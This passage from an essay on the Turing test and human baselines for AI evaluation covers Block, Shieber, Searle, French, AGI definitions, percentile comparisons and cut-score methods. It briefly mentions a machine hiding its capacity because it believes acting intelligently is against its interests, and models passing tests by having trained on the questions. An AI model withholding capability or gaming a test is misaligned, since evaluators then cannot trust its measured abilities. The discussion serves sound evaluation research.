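Shieber explains the first premise with a black dartboard that has a red patch of unknown size. If you throw four darts at random and three land on red, the patch might still be small. If 75 out of 100 land on red, it almost certainly covers more than half the board. He credits a machine with a general capacity if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. To pass the test, it must do so in 75% of the conversations sampled. The chance that a machine without the capacity passes is then less than e^(−k/16), where k is the number of conversations and e is about 2.718. That limit is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 140 million for 300. For ten conversations it is more than one in two, which is almost no guarantee.

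For the second premise, Shieber uses an estimate that each character of English carries about one bit, so every extra character doubles the number of messages the table must cover. He allows the universe 10²⁰⁰ bits of storage, though later work in physics puts the limit nearer 10¹²⁰. The table outgrows 10²⁰⁰ bits after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. It would outgrow even 10¹²⁰⁰ bits after about 800 words. By the same arithmetic, a machine with a trillion terabits of storage would run out after about 16 words of questioning.

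The argument's weak point is its assumption that the questions are a random sample of everything a person could type. Real interrogators do not choose questions that way. Most of those in Jones and Bergen's games made small talk, and a modest table of replies to common remarks would handle small talk much better than the full range of English. Shieber himself warns of the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to subjects that the machine can handle. A transcript of such a demonstration looks just like a transcript of a real test, so only the person who chose the questions and kept them secret has the full evidence.

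Because of this gap, someone might actually be able to build a version of Block's machine. Block suggests combining a fairly small set of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. He points out that the machine need only do as well as most people, who misread questions and get bored. McDermott replies that nobody has produced a short list of tricks that would work, and that the burden of proof is on whoever claims to have one.

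McDermott's main argument is against Block's claim that the machine has no intelligence. Suppose that scientists write a program that models a human mind, and that we accept it as intelligent. An automatic procedure could in principle convert this program, step by step, into an equivalent table, without any programmer thinking up the replies. McDermott concludes that the table might be as intelligent as the program, only with a shorter life. This removes Block's reason for his second premise but does not show that the premise is false, because a conversion that keeps every reply the same might still lose whatever made the program intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a peer-reviewed reply to Block, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

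### Searle's Chinese room

Block objected to one very simple machine. John Searle, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), objected to every machine that works by running a program:

1. Someone who knows no Chinese could sit in a room, follow English instructions for matching Chinese characters with other characters, and hand out answers as good as a native speaker's.
2. That person would not understand Chinese.
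3. A computer running the same program does nothing that the person does not do.
4. Therefore, running a program that gives the right answers is not sufficient for understanding.

The best-known answer to Searle's Chinese room argument is the systems reply. Its defenders argue that the person in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the instructions and the notes. If anything in the room understands Chinese, they say, it is the whole system, just as a person can understand English although no single brain cell does. Searle responded that the person could memorise the instructions and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese. Defenders answer that a program running in someone's head might understand things that the person does not.

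The systems reply shows that the person's ignorance of Chinese leaves open whether the room understands it, so Searle needs some other reason to think that manipulating symbols can never amount to understanding. Shieber calls that belief an article of faith, too vague to argue against.

### Intelligent machines that would fail

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), Robert French worried about the opposite mistake. An interrogator might ask how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal. English speakers tend to agree it is a bad one, because of associations they have picked up over a lifetime and cannot easily explain. French called such questions subcognitive. The interrogator could ask a group of people a list of these questions beforehand, then see which witness's answers were closer to the group's average.

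French's premises are that only something that had lived a human life would answer these questions as humans do, and that a thing can be intelligent without having lived one. If both are true, the imitation game detects humans rather than intelligence, and an intelligent Martian would fail it. French compared the game to a test of flight invented on an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Something passes only if the islanders cannot tell its radar track from a seagull's, so helicopters and bats fail.

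Turing had already conceded that a thinking machine might fail his game, so French's conclusion does not contradict him. French's first premise looks weaker than it did in 1990. Language models have not lived human lives, but they learn from the writing of people who have, and the tests they have passed suggest that this is enough to answer ordinary questions. It may not be enough to answer French's questions, which few interrogators think to ask.

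Block also expected some intelligent machines to fail, because a good judge might spot their "machinish" style. Shieber regards it as settled that passing may be sufficient for intelligence but is not necessary. This asymmetry arises because the test relies on imitation, so the interrogator gives the same verdict whether a machine cannot think or only thinks unlike a person.

*Turing Test Considered Harmful* (Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, 1995) argues that imitating humans is a poor goal for the science of artificial intelligence, just as fooling birds would be a poor goal for aircraft designers. Scientists who aim to pass the test have to copy human peculiarities, including weaknesses, which are not what makes intelligence useful or worth explaining. The prompt in the Finnish experiment, for instance, would have made the model worse at almost any other job.

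Defenders of a behavioural test can reply that passing it may be good evidence of intelligence even if it is a poor goal. A normal thermometer reading is good evidence that a patient has no fever, even though a doctor who cared only about the reading could cool the thermometer. But a result becomes weaker evidence when someone aims for it, as experimenters do when they search for the most convincing prompt.

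### A lasting capacity, and evidence for it

Harnad, who criticised the 2014 result, wants to keep the test but change what counts as passing. In his University of Southampton article, he starts from the fact that we cannot observe other people's minds and have to infer them from what people do. If a machine could do everything a person with a mind can do, we would have the same grounds for crediting it with a mind. He therefore asks for a capacity that lasts a lifetime rather than a count of fooled judges. Comparing the machine with a person becomes useful only at the end of the research, when the machine already seems to have the capacity. He adds that the real test would need a robot, since people can do more than talk.

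Block's discussion answers well the demand that a test last a lifetime. People die, so few could pass a ninety-year test and none could pass a five-hundred-year one. Any test that humans can pass must therefore have a time limit. With Shieber's sampling, a time-limited test can still provide evidence of a capacity, provided that the sample includes conversations as long as the ones people care about. A machine might do well for an hour but lose track of the conversation after a week, and no number of one-hour conversations would reveal that.

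James Moor made the most modest claim for the test in *An Analysis of the Turing Test* (1976). According to Shieber, Moor held that a pass is good inductive evidence of thinking but neither defines nor proves it, so later evidence could overturn the verdict. A critic named Stalker replied in 1978 that a pass was better explained by the machine following a computational procedure. Moor answered that intelligence explained it at least as well. They were discussing a hypothetical machine, but in 2026 *Nature* published much the same dispute about existing machines.

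### The exchange in *Nature*

In the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) claim there is clear evidence that it does. They apply the rule, mentioned earlier, that assessors should not demand more of machines than of humans. Since nobody looks inside other people's heads to check for intelligence, they see no need to look inside a model.

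The comment by Chen and colleagues uses three levels of evidence, according to Erika Johnson's description for the University of California. The lowest is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The next includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues argue that the best models have reached the first two. They decline to draw an exact line because, as Daily Nous quotes them, "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". That is true, but an arbitrary threshold can still be used to decide individual cases, as a speed limit is.

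Some critics objected to the concepts. Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* objects that nobody can establish that AI has intelligence without first making clear what having it would mean. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question itself and to the comment's slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". Daniel Story, a commenter at Daily Nous, argued that the comment makes a similar slip by changing its own pass threshold. It begins by defining AGI as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, but later dismisses the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans, although some of those tasks involve moving about.

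In *AI and the human mind*, a letter published in *Nature* in April, Vannacci (2026) rejects the comparison with people. Vannacci argues that we explain what people do by their intelligence because we have no complete account of how human minds work. But we built language models, and we know that they work by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, and that only behaviour it could not fully explain would be evidence of intelligence.

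This is Stalker's argument again, and it rules out too much. Everything a program does follows from its mechanism, so no program could ever supply the evidence Vannacci asks for. By the same reasoning, people would no longer count as intelligent once neuroscientists fully explained the brain. The argument also assumes more knowledge than anyone has. Engineers know how they trained the models to predict text, but Leon Bergen says in Johnson's article that nobody has a detailed account of how the resulting abilities arose.

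Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus wrote another reply in *Nature* and also published a longer version. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that different processes can produce similar behaviour, so good test results do not show that a model has the abilities a person would need to get them. They cite pigeons that learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including new ones, without any sign of flexible reasoning beyond that task. They also describe a study in which models and humans rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement and the models gave confident answers.

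This difference is real, but the researchers found it from behaviour alone, by recording how sure each rater was and including cases with poor evidence. The finding therefore supports writing better behavioural tests more than it supports the claim that such tests cannot settle the matter.

In the discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised Block's table against the comment and added an argument that does not need the table. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but a glance is no longer enough once the shopper learns that many people have been working hard to make things that look like fruit. Engineers have worked hard to build machines that write like people, so Maudlin thinks it reasonable to ask for more evidence from a machine than from a person who behaves in the same way. He is right that the origin of a performance affects what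 we can infer from it, but this is only a reason to examine the performance more closely. Maudlin goes further and holds that no output alone could show that a machine is intelligent.

### When the question is only what a system can do

Shieber describes two ways of thinking about intelligence. People who reject Turing's test treat intelligence like a cold, which has a hidden cause, so a boy can fake the symptoms by coughing and staying in bed. Those who accept the test treat intelligence like fluency in Italian, where it makes no sense to say that someone who has chatted perfectly for an hour is only pretending to be fluent.

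Whatever is true of intelligence, many of the abilities people want to test are like fluency. Searle's argument has no bearing on whether a model can break into a computer network, because a program that breaks in has that ability whether or not it understands networks. Vannacci's argument doesn't apply either, because explaining how a model did something does not make it any less able to do it.

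Block acknowledges that his complete table would have the capacity to reply sensibly. Similarly, a complete table of instructions for breaking into networks would be as dangerous as an expert. The practical worry is an incomplete table that happens to contain the answers to the test. A model that was trained on the test questions can pass without having the capacity being tested, just as a student who has memorised last year's exam paper can score full marks on it and fail this year's. Shieber's remedy is to draw fresh questions from the whole range that matters and keep them secret. Block's chess story suggests also checking that the candidate is not passing on someone else's moves. A model with internet access might find the answer there, and whether that counts depends on whether it would have the same access in use.

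French's objection does not apply when the pass threshold specifies a task and does not require the machine to resemble people. If the task is to find a flaw in a program, a machine that finds it passes, even if no human would use its method. The objection applies again if judges mark the work and give credit for using a familiar method.

Failures also become more informative once evaluators score the task itself, because Shieber's sampling argument applies to failures as well as passes. A system that succeeds at 90% of tasks has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring below 75% on a random sample of 100. But this calculation rules out only bad luck as the reason for a low score. Block distinguishes the capacity to act intelligently from the disposition to do so, and gives the example of a machine programmed to believe that acting intelligently is against its interests. A poor prompt can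 also hide a capacity. GPT-4.5 did far worse without its persona, and running more games without it would only have measured the low score more precisely.

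## Which humans the machine must match

When evaluators score performance on the task itself, the machine no longer has to resemble a person, but they usually still need human scores to interpret its result. A model that answers 44% of a set of virology questions correctly could be useless or outstanding, depending on how virologists do on the same questions. Many people therefore set the pass threshold at "human level", but that threshold is incomplete unless they specify which humans the machine must match.

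### Percentiles of skilled adults

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) rates AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. The lowest level of performance, Emerging, means "equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human". A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th, and an Exceptional system the 99th. A Superhuman system "outperforms 100% of humans".

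Morris and colleagues count only "skilled" adults, so they would compare a machine's written English only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This restriction greatly raises the threshold for rare skills. If one adult in a hundred can do a task at all, the median of those who can is ahead of 99.5% of all adults. Without the restriction, percentiles for rare skills would be misleading. Somebody who knows fifty words of Finnish is well above the 99th percentile of the world's adults, since hardly anyone knows any.

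The paper that proposes this rule does not follow it. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because the system "produces images of higher quality than most people are able to draw". The rule requires DALL-E 2 to match the 90th percentile of people who can draw. It may have done so, but drawing better than most people does not show this, because most people draw badly.

Morris and colleagues require a general system at a given level to reach that level on "most" cognitive tasks. They expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, since people also have gaps, and they leave the number to later research. They also say that finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at some level. This conflicts with the first requirement, because if the required share were 95%, a system could fail a few such tasks and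 still pass. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the scheme's division of systems into narrow and general, and would replace it with five levels of generality.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) adopts the scale, using "AGI" for a system at roughly the human median on most cognitive tasks, which is the Competent level. It uses "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. The paper describes ASI as similar to Morris and colleagues' top level, but ASI is harder to reach. No single person could design an airliner, so a machine might be better at it than any individual and still be worse than a company.

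### A well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the machine to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It adapts the tests that psychologists use to measure human abilities and groups them into ten domains, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each domain is worth 10%, and a system that solves all the tasks scores 100% and counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

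Hendrycks and colleagues say they mean the abilities of one such adult, not the combined knowledge of all of them. This is hard to believe given their sample questions, which include the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of the Guardian Council in Iran, and the use of contrapposto in Greek sculpture. Many well-educated adults could answer one of these, but few could answer all three. Someone with a 90% chance of succeeding at each of fifty unrelated tasks would succeed at all fifty about once in 200 attempts. A threshold of 100% may therefore be closer to the combined abilities of many adults than to those of any real one, though only a trial on real adults could show how close.

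Google DeepMind's later proposal starts with such a trial. In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues argued in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that existing efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with human performance. They would give people and machines the same tasks, covering ten "faculties" that overlap with the ten domains. The human sample would be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. This is an advance on an imagined well-educated adult because researchers could recruit such a sample. They would still have to choose a country, because adults who finish secondary school are a much more select group in some countries than in others.

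### Elite specialists

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, wanted the machine to match leading experts. He thought that Turing's game mostly tested breadth, so in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003) he proposed a game to test depth of reasoning. The human players are members of the US National Academies, who are distinguished scientists, engineers and doctors. The organisers choose three fields, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, one Academy member questions a hidden colleague and a hidden computer and tries to tell which is which. They may talk entirely in the field's jargon, so the computer's everyday English does not matter.

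This comparison group is very demanding, but the pass rule is lenient. The computer passes if just one of the three judges cannot reliably pick it out. If each judge plays a single game and has an 80% chance of spotting the computer, at least one will get it wrong in about 49% of contests. Feigenbaum says the game can be repeated with other Academy members, which would help if the organisers fixed the number of repeats beforehand.

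Feigenbaum took the one-in-three rule from a challenge set by another computer scientist, Jim Gray, to "win the imitation game 30% of the time". Gray had turned Turing's forecast into a pass mark, and Feigenbaum then adopted it for a different test.

Because Feigenbaum kept the format of an imitation game, a computer could also fail by being too good. He expected an "ultraintelligent" computer to be easy to distinguish from an Academy member, since it would offer correct theories that no human had come up with.

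The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) set a similar standard across all subjects. Its members dated the arrival of AGI to the moment a system can pass an imitation game against "a top-5% human who has access to experts on various topics", with judges who make a real effort to identify the machine. The access to experts matters more than the top-5% requirement, because it means the machine is in effect competing with a team.

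### Workers and what they cost

Surveys about the future of AI usually compare machines with workers. An early questionnaire, which *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reproduces, described a machine that can do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". Read literally, this is an easy threshold, since a typical human has no training in surgery or most other professions. Respondents presumably pictured a typical member of each profession instead.

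The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 with a stricter wording. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), high-level machine intelligence arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". For the later survey, AI Impacts told respondents to consider what is feasible, not what employers adopt, and to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The definition does not specify whether the machine must beat the average worker or the best one. It also requires the machine to be cheaper, so the same machine could pass in a high-wage country and fail in a low-wage one.

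Respondents may not take "every task" literally. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest survey round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Respondents gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, yet it was 56 years later. The surveyors reported no clear reason for so large a gap, though they think differences in definition and wording explain part of it. A threshold is a poor basis for plans if rewording it shifts experts' forecasts by half a century.

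The most detailed wording comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports a survey from April and May 2026. A commercially available system must "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation" on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The institute asked when most of its panellists would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, expected it in 2047.

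However, a footnote in the same report describes the bar differently, as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. In an occupation with a million workers, 100,000 are at or above the 90th percentile, and only one is at the top.

| Source | People to match | Range of tasks | Limit on the machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, Competent level | Median of "skilled adults" | Most cognitive tasks | None |
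| Hendrycks and colleagues | "A well-educated adult" | All tasks in ten cognitive domains | None |
| Feigenbaum | Members of the US National Academies | One of three specialist fields | None |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | "Human workers" | "Every task" | Less than the workers |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professionals | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Five times the workers |

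A machine can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose a system does an accountant's work better than 95% of accountants do, but at three times the cost. In accountancy, it meets the Forecasting Research Institute's standard but fails AI Impacts'. If it can do nothing else, it also falls far short of the standard of a well-educated adult.

### How many years the choice is worth

For a few tasks, researchers have dated when machines passed weak human performers and when they passed strong ones. Between those dates, people could have agreed on every fact about a machine's performance and still disagreed about whether it had reached "human level".

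| Task | Machine passes weak performers | Machine passes strong performers | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginners, 1957 | Highest human rating, 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginners, by 1987 | Top-ranked player, 2017 | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginners | High professional level | About 20 years |
| Image recognition | Untrained people, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 years |

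The chess figures come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. A beginner has about 800 points, an average player 1,500 and a professional 2,200. By the usual formula, a player with a 700-point lead should score about 98%, so the average player should nearly always beat the beginner and lose to the professional. If machines had improved in a straight line from 1957 to 2006, they would have passed the average player in about 1973 and the professional in about 1990. The real path was surely less even, but the date of "human-level chess" could have fallen anywhere within half a century, depending on which human the machine had to match.

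AI Impacts uses 2006 as the date when a chess program overtook Kasparov, because a program called Rybka then had a rating of 2,902 and Kasparov had 2,851. It does not use Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov, because winning the match did not make Deep Blue the stronger player overall. The rating comparison is also rough, because programs and people earned their ratings mostly against different opponents.

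Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, faced the same problem with AlphaGo, which beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in a three-game match in May 2017. By October, a new version could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. She reasons that if the May version would have won more than 11% of a long series against Ke Jie, the October version would have won more than half. This makes 2017 a reasonable date for AI reaching the top of the human range. The date for the bottom, 1987, is much less certain, because early Go programs did not play in tournaments and the evidence is informed guesswork. The figure for StarCraft, a strategy video game, also comes from AI Impacts.

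Image recognition is the exception. In the ImageNet contest, a program gets five guesses at what a picture shows. For the untrained group, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) used five people drawn from its own staff and friends. They were right on 74% to 89% of pictures, with a median of 81%. In 2012 the program AlexNet was right on 84.7%, which beat the median but not the best of the five. A later program, GoogLeNet, was right on 93.3%. It would have beaten all five, but it lost to a person who had practised on several hundred pictures and was right on 94.9%. In 2015 another program beat that person's score, with 95.5%.

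That last victory is less certain than its date suggests. The trained person labelled 1,500 pictures, so the 5.1% error rate has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, and the program won by 0.6 points on a different set of pictures. Nobody knows how well a large group of talented, well-practised people would do, because few people practise labelling ImageNet pictures.

For other tasks, the human comparison group leaves out less skilled people. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* tried to measure how long machines took to go from the worst human performance to the best, and found that researchers had tested some programs only against experts. If a program loses to experts, such a test cannot show whether it already outperforms everyone else.

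When machines improve as fast as they did on ImageNet, choosing another comparison group changes the date of a pass by only a few years, but it can still change whether a machine passes on a particular day. In 2025, Götting, Medeiros and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists got about 22% right on average, even with internet access and questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 got about 44% right and outscored 94% of the experts. On this test, it would therefore pass if the threshold were the 90th percentile of specialists, but fail if it were the 99th.

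If the pass mark were fixed at half the questions, both o3 and the average virologist would fail. The virologists' low score could mean that the questions are extremely hard, or that virologists disagree about some of the answers. If they disagree, part of o3's lead may come from its answers matching those of the people who wrote the answer key.

### Better than everyone tested

A developer may want to claim that a machine beats all humans, but can test it only against a sample. The larger the sample, the better its best member is likely to be. If a randomly chosen person scores below the machine with probability p, the machine beats all n people in a random sample with probability pⁿ.

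Suppose that human scores follow a normal distribution and that the machine always scores two standard deviations above the human mean. It then beats 97.7% of people. The table compares this machine with human samples of different sizes. It also gives the best human score on an IQ-style scale, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

| People tested | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean | The same on an IQ-type scale | Chance that the machine beats everyone |
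|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 123 | 79% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 138 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 149 | About 1 in 10 billion |

The developer will probably be able to announce that the machine outperformed every human tested if the sample is ten people, but almost certainly not if it is a thousand. The same calculation, which assumes that scores follow a bell curve, puts the best of eight billion people about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean, but that assumption is unreliable so far from the mean.

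Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a machine to match the best person in their sample on every faculty, but preferred the 99th percentile, noting that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Their paper does not quite separate the two standards, because the text cites a chart as an example of the 99th percentile while the caption says the system shown beats the sample maximum. A percentile is the better choice because, unlike the maximum, it does not tend to rise as the sample grows. A sample of 10,000 people gives a more precise estimate of the same 99th percentile than a sample of 1,000. The percentile also depends less on one person's luck, since about ten people in a sample of 1,000 score above it.

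Estimating a percentile requires enough people. Twenty experts are too few to locate the 99th percentile of experts, so an evaluator who has only twenty should not set a threshold that depends on it.

### Above the median on everything

The definitions that cover many abilities also raise the problem of how to combine the scores. The two invented machines below are scored on the ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues list, in standard deviations from the human median.

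| Faculty | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | +0.1 | +1 |
| Generation | +0.3 | +3 |
| Attention | +0.2 | +1 |
| Learning | +0.1 | −2 |
| Memory | +0.3 | +3 |
| Reasoning | +0.2 | +2 |
| Metacognition | +0.1 | −1 |
| Executive functions | +0.2 | −1 |
| Problem solving | +0.3 | +3 |
| Social cognition | +0.2 | +1 |
| **Average** | **+0.2** | **+1.0** |
| **Faculties above the median** | **10** | **7** |

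Machine B has a much higher average than Machine A, but it learns worse than about 98% of people and is poor at planning and at monitoring its own thinking. Machine A is only slightly above the human median, but it is above it on every faculty. Both machines pass if the threshold is an average above the human median, but only Machine A passes if the threshold applies to each faculty separately.

Today's models look more like Machine B. In the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. They add up equally weighted domains, each worth ten points, so a system with that zero and perfect scores everywhere else would reach 90%. It would still fail, because their pass threshold is 100%, which requires full marks in every domain. But adding up the domains this way can mislead anyone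 who reads GPT-5's total of 57% as more than halfway to AGI.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) holds that general intelligence requires sufficient ability in every domain, and replaces the ordinary average with a range of averages. To compute each one, you raise every score to a power p, average the results, and take the p-th root. With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. Smaller values of p give more weight to the weakest scores, and as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. GPT-5's ten scores have an ordinary average of 57% and a geometric mean of 0%. Zero seems too harsh for a system that can do so much, but the gap between the two averages is useful because it would be small for a system without serious weaknesses.

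*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the models Hendrycks and colleagues tested do not match a well-educated adult, because a match has to hold across all the abilities. Whether this strict standard is fair depends on how many adults would meet it themselves.

Scoring above the median on every faculty is much harder than being a median person. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The true share is higher, because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the share would be one in eleven, so ten people out of eleven would fail a threshold that sounds like "as good as an ordinary person".

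Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match the abilities of at least half of the human sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the people in the bottom half for memory are not all in the bottom half for reasoning. If the correlation between each pair of faculties is 0.5, a system just above every median would outperform only about 9% of people on all ten. If "human-level" means that the machine could stand in for a randomly chosen person at anything, its scores need to be far above the median.

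The Forecasting Research Institute's definition goes further by setting a standard no human meets, since nobody is at the 90th percentile of lawyers, radiologists and software engineers at once. That may be the right threshold for forecasting when machines could take over most office work, but "human-level" would be a misleading name for it.

### Measuring the comparison group

After choosing a comparison group, evaluators have to test some of its members, and many do this badly. In a 2025 review, Kevin Wei and colleagues examined 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support reliable comparisons between people and machines, including the common claim that a model is "superhuman".

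A small sample gives an imprecise estimate of human performance. If ten people average 60% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average for the whole group could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 71%. A model that scores 65% might be above or below it. People who are easy to recruit, such as colleagues and friends, may also differ from the group specified in the threshold.

Pay, instructions and time also affect how well people do. The five untrained people in the ImageNet comparison had no time limit and stopped when they lost patience with improving their guesses. Payment for correct answers might have kept them working longer. Practice probably mattered more, as their median error rate was 19% and the trained annotator's was 5.1%. Participants who are bored, rushed or confused about the task lower the human baseline, which makes false passes more likely. Because boredom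 affects only the human scores, the evaluator has to decide whether the threshold should reflect what people typically do or what they can do when they try.

Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to work under the same conditions, with the same instructions, response format and tools. But if a test of memory for historical events lets the machine search the internet, it measures how well the machine searches. Giving people a search engine too makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure memory. Morris and colleagues would choose people's tools according to how the machine will be used. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a person who has modern driver-assistance technology, because the car would replace that driver.

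Readers can allow for such choices only if evaluators report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, says developers should report how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers should also describe the resources participants could use and any differences between the human and model tests. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why and offer another point of reference, such as expert judgement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable gaps, some of which developers could close by copying one another's best practice.

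A baseline also needs a date, because people's performance changes, partly thanks to machines. The highest human chess rating on record is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, from 2014, and AI Impacts thinks it would probably have been lower if top players had not had chess programs to learn from. The Forecasting Research Institute fixes its standard at how professionals performed in 2025, so the standard will not rise as workers get better with AI tools. But anyone applying the definition in 2040 will need good records of what professionals could do in 2025.

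## Setting the cut score and the decision rule

A human baseline shows how well people do on a test, but someone still has to decide what score counts as a pass. Bodies that license doctors, nurses and other professionals make this decision for their exams. Since the 1950s, specialists in educational testing have developed methods for it, called standard setting. The methods rely on panels of experts, who can often agree on a cut score before any candidate sits the exam.

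Cizek (1996), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores*, borrows the distinction between a performance standard and a cut score from another testing specialist, Michael Kane. A performance standard is the lowest level of ability that is adequate for some purpose, such as giving patients safe doses of a drug. A cut score is the score that represents that level on a particular test. Experienced nurses know a lot about safe dosing but may not know whether the adequate level corresponds to 60% or 75% on a new exam.

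### The Angoff method

In the method named after the testing specialist William Angoff, each expert pictures a candidate just good enough to pass. For every question, the expert estimates the chance that this candidate would answer correctly. The cut score is the sum of these chances. If a test has five questions and the estimates are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the cut score is 3.2 out of 5.

Nobody can score 3.2, so the organisers have to round it, and Cizek recommends rounding up. On a test this short, a candidate with exactly these chances would get at least three questions right 77% of the time, but at least four only 39% of the time. On a test of 200 questions, rounding hardly matters, though a candidate whose expected score equals the cut score will still fail about half the time.

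Angoff's main proposal in 1971 was a simpler method, in which experts judge only whether the borderline candidate would get each question right. In a footnote, he described the version most people now use, in which experts estimate the probability of a right answer.

A panel averages its members' cut scores, often after a second round in which they can compare their ratings. In an example from Cizek, 13 judges rated ten questions twice. Their cut scores ranged from 57% to 82% in the first round and from 63% to 79% in the second, while the average rose only from 72.6% to 73.8%. Cizek warns that such convergence may only mean that one judge dominated the discussion.

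Experts who don't discuss their ratings can disagree widely about where to set a cut score. Kassab, Shadan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, had ten lecturers independently rate the 120 questions of a medical school exam. The resulting cut scores averaged 69% and ranged from 59% for the most lenient lecturer to 81% for the strictest. The 73 students who took the exam averaged 75%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If their scores followed a bell curve, about 85% of them would have passed under the most lenient lecturer and about 33% under the strictest.

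Part of the trouble is that experts picture different borderline candidates. In 1993, a National Academy of Education report on the main US national school assessment called the method "fundamentally flawed", because people may be unable to form a clear idea of such a candidate or keep it in mind. *The Bookmark Procedure for Setting Cut-Scores and Finalizing Performance Standards* (Lin, 2006) reports that panellists also tend to overestimate how well candidates will do on hard questions and underestimate how well they will do on easy ones. These errors partly cancel out on an exam with both kinds of question, but they would push the cut score too high on a test made up only of hard questions, as many AI tests are.

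### Bookmarks and contrasting groups

Testing specialists introduced the bookmark method in 1996 to make the experts' task easier. The organisers use candidates' results to arrange the questions from easiest to hardest. Each panellist reads through them in order and places a bookmark where a borderline candidate's chance of answering correctly drops below 67%. The panellists discuss their choices in small groups and place their bookmarks again. Before the third and final round, they learn what share of candidates would reach each level. The median bookmark sets the cut score, which is the level of ability that gives a candidate a 67% chance of answering the last question before the bookmark correctly.

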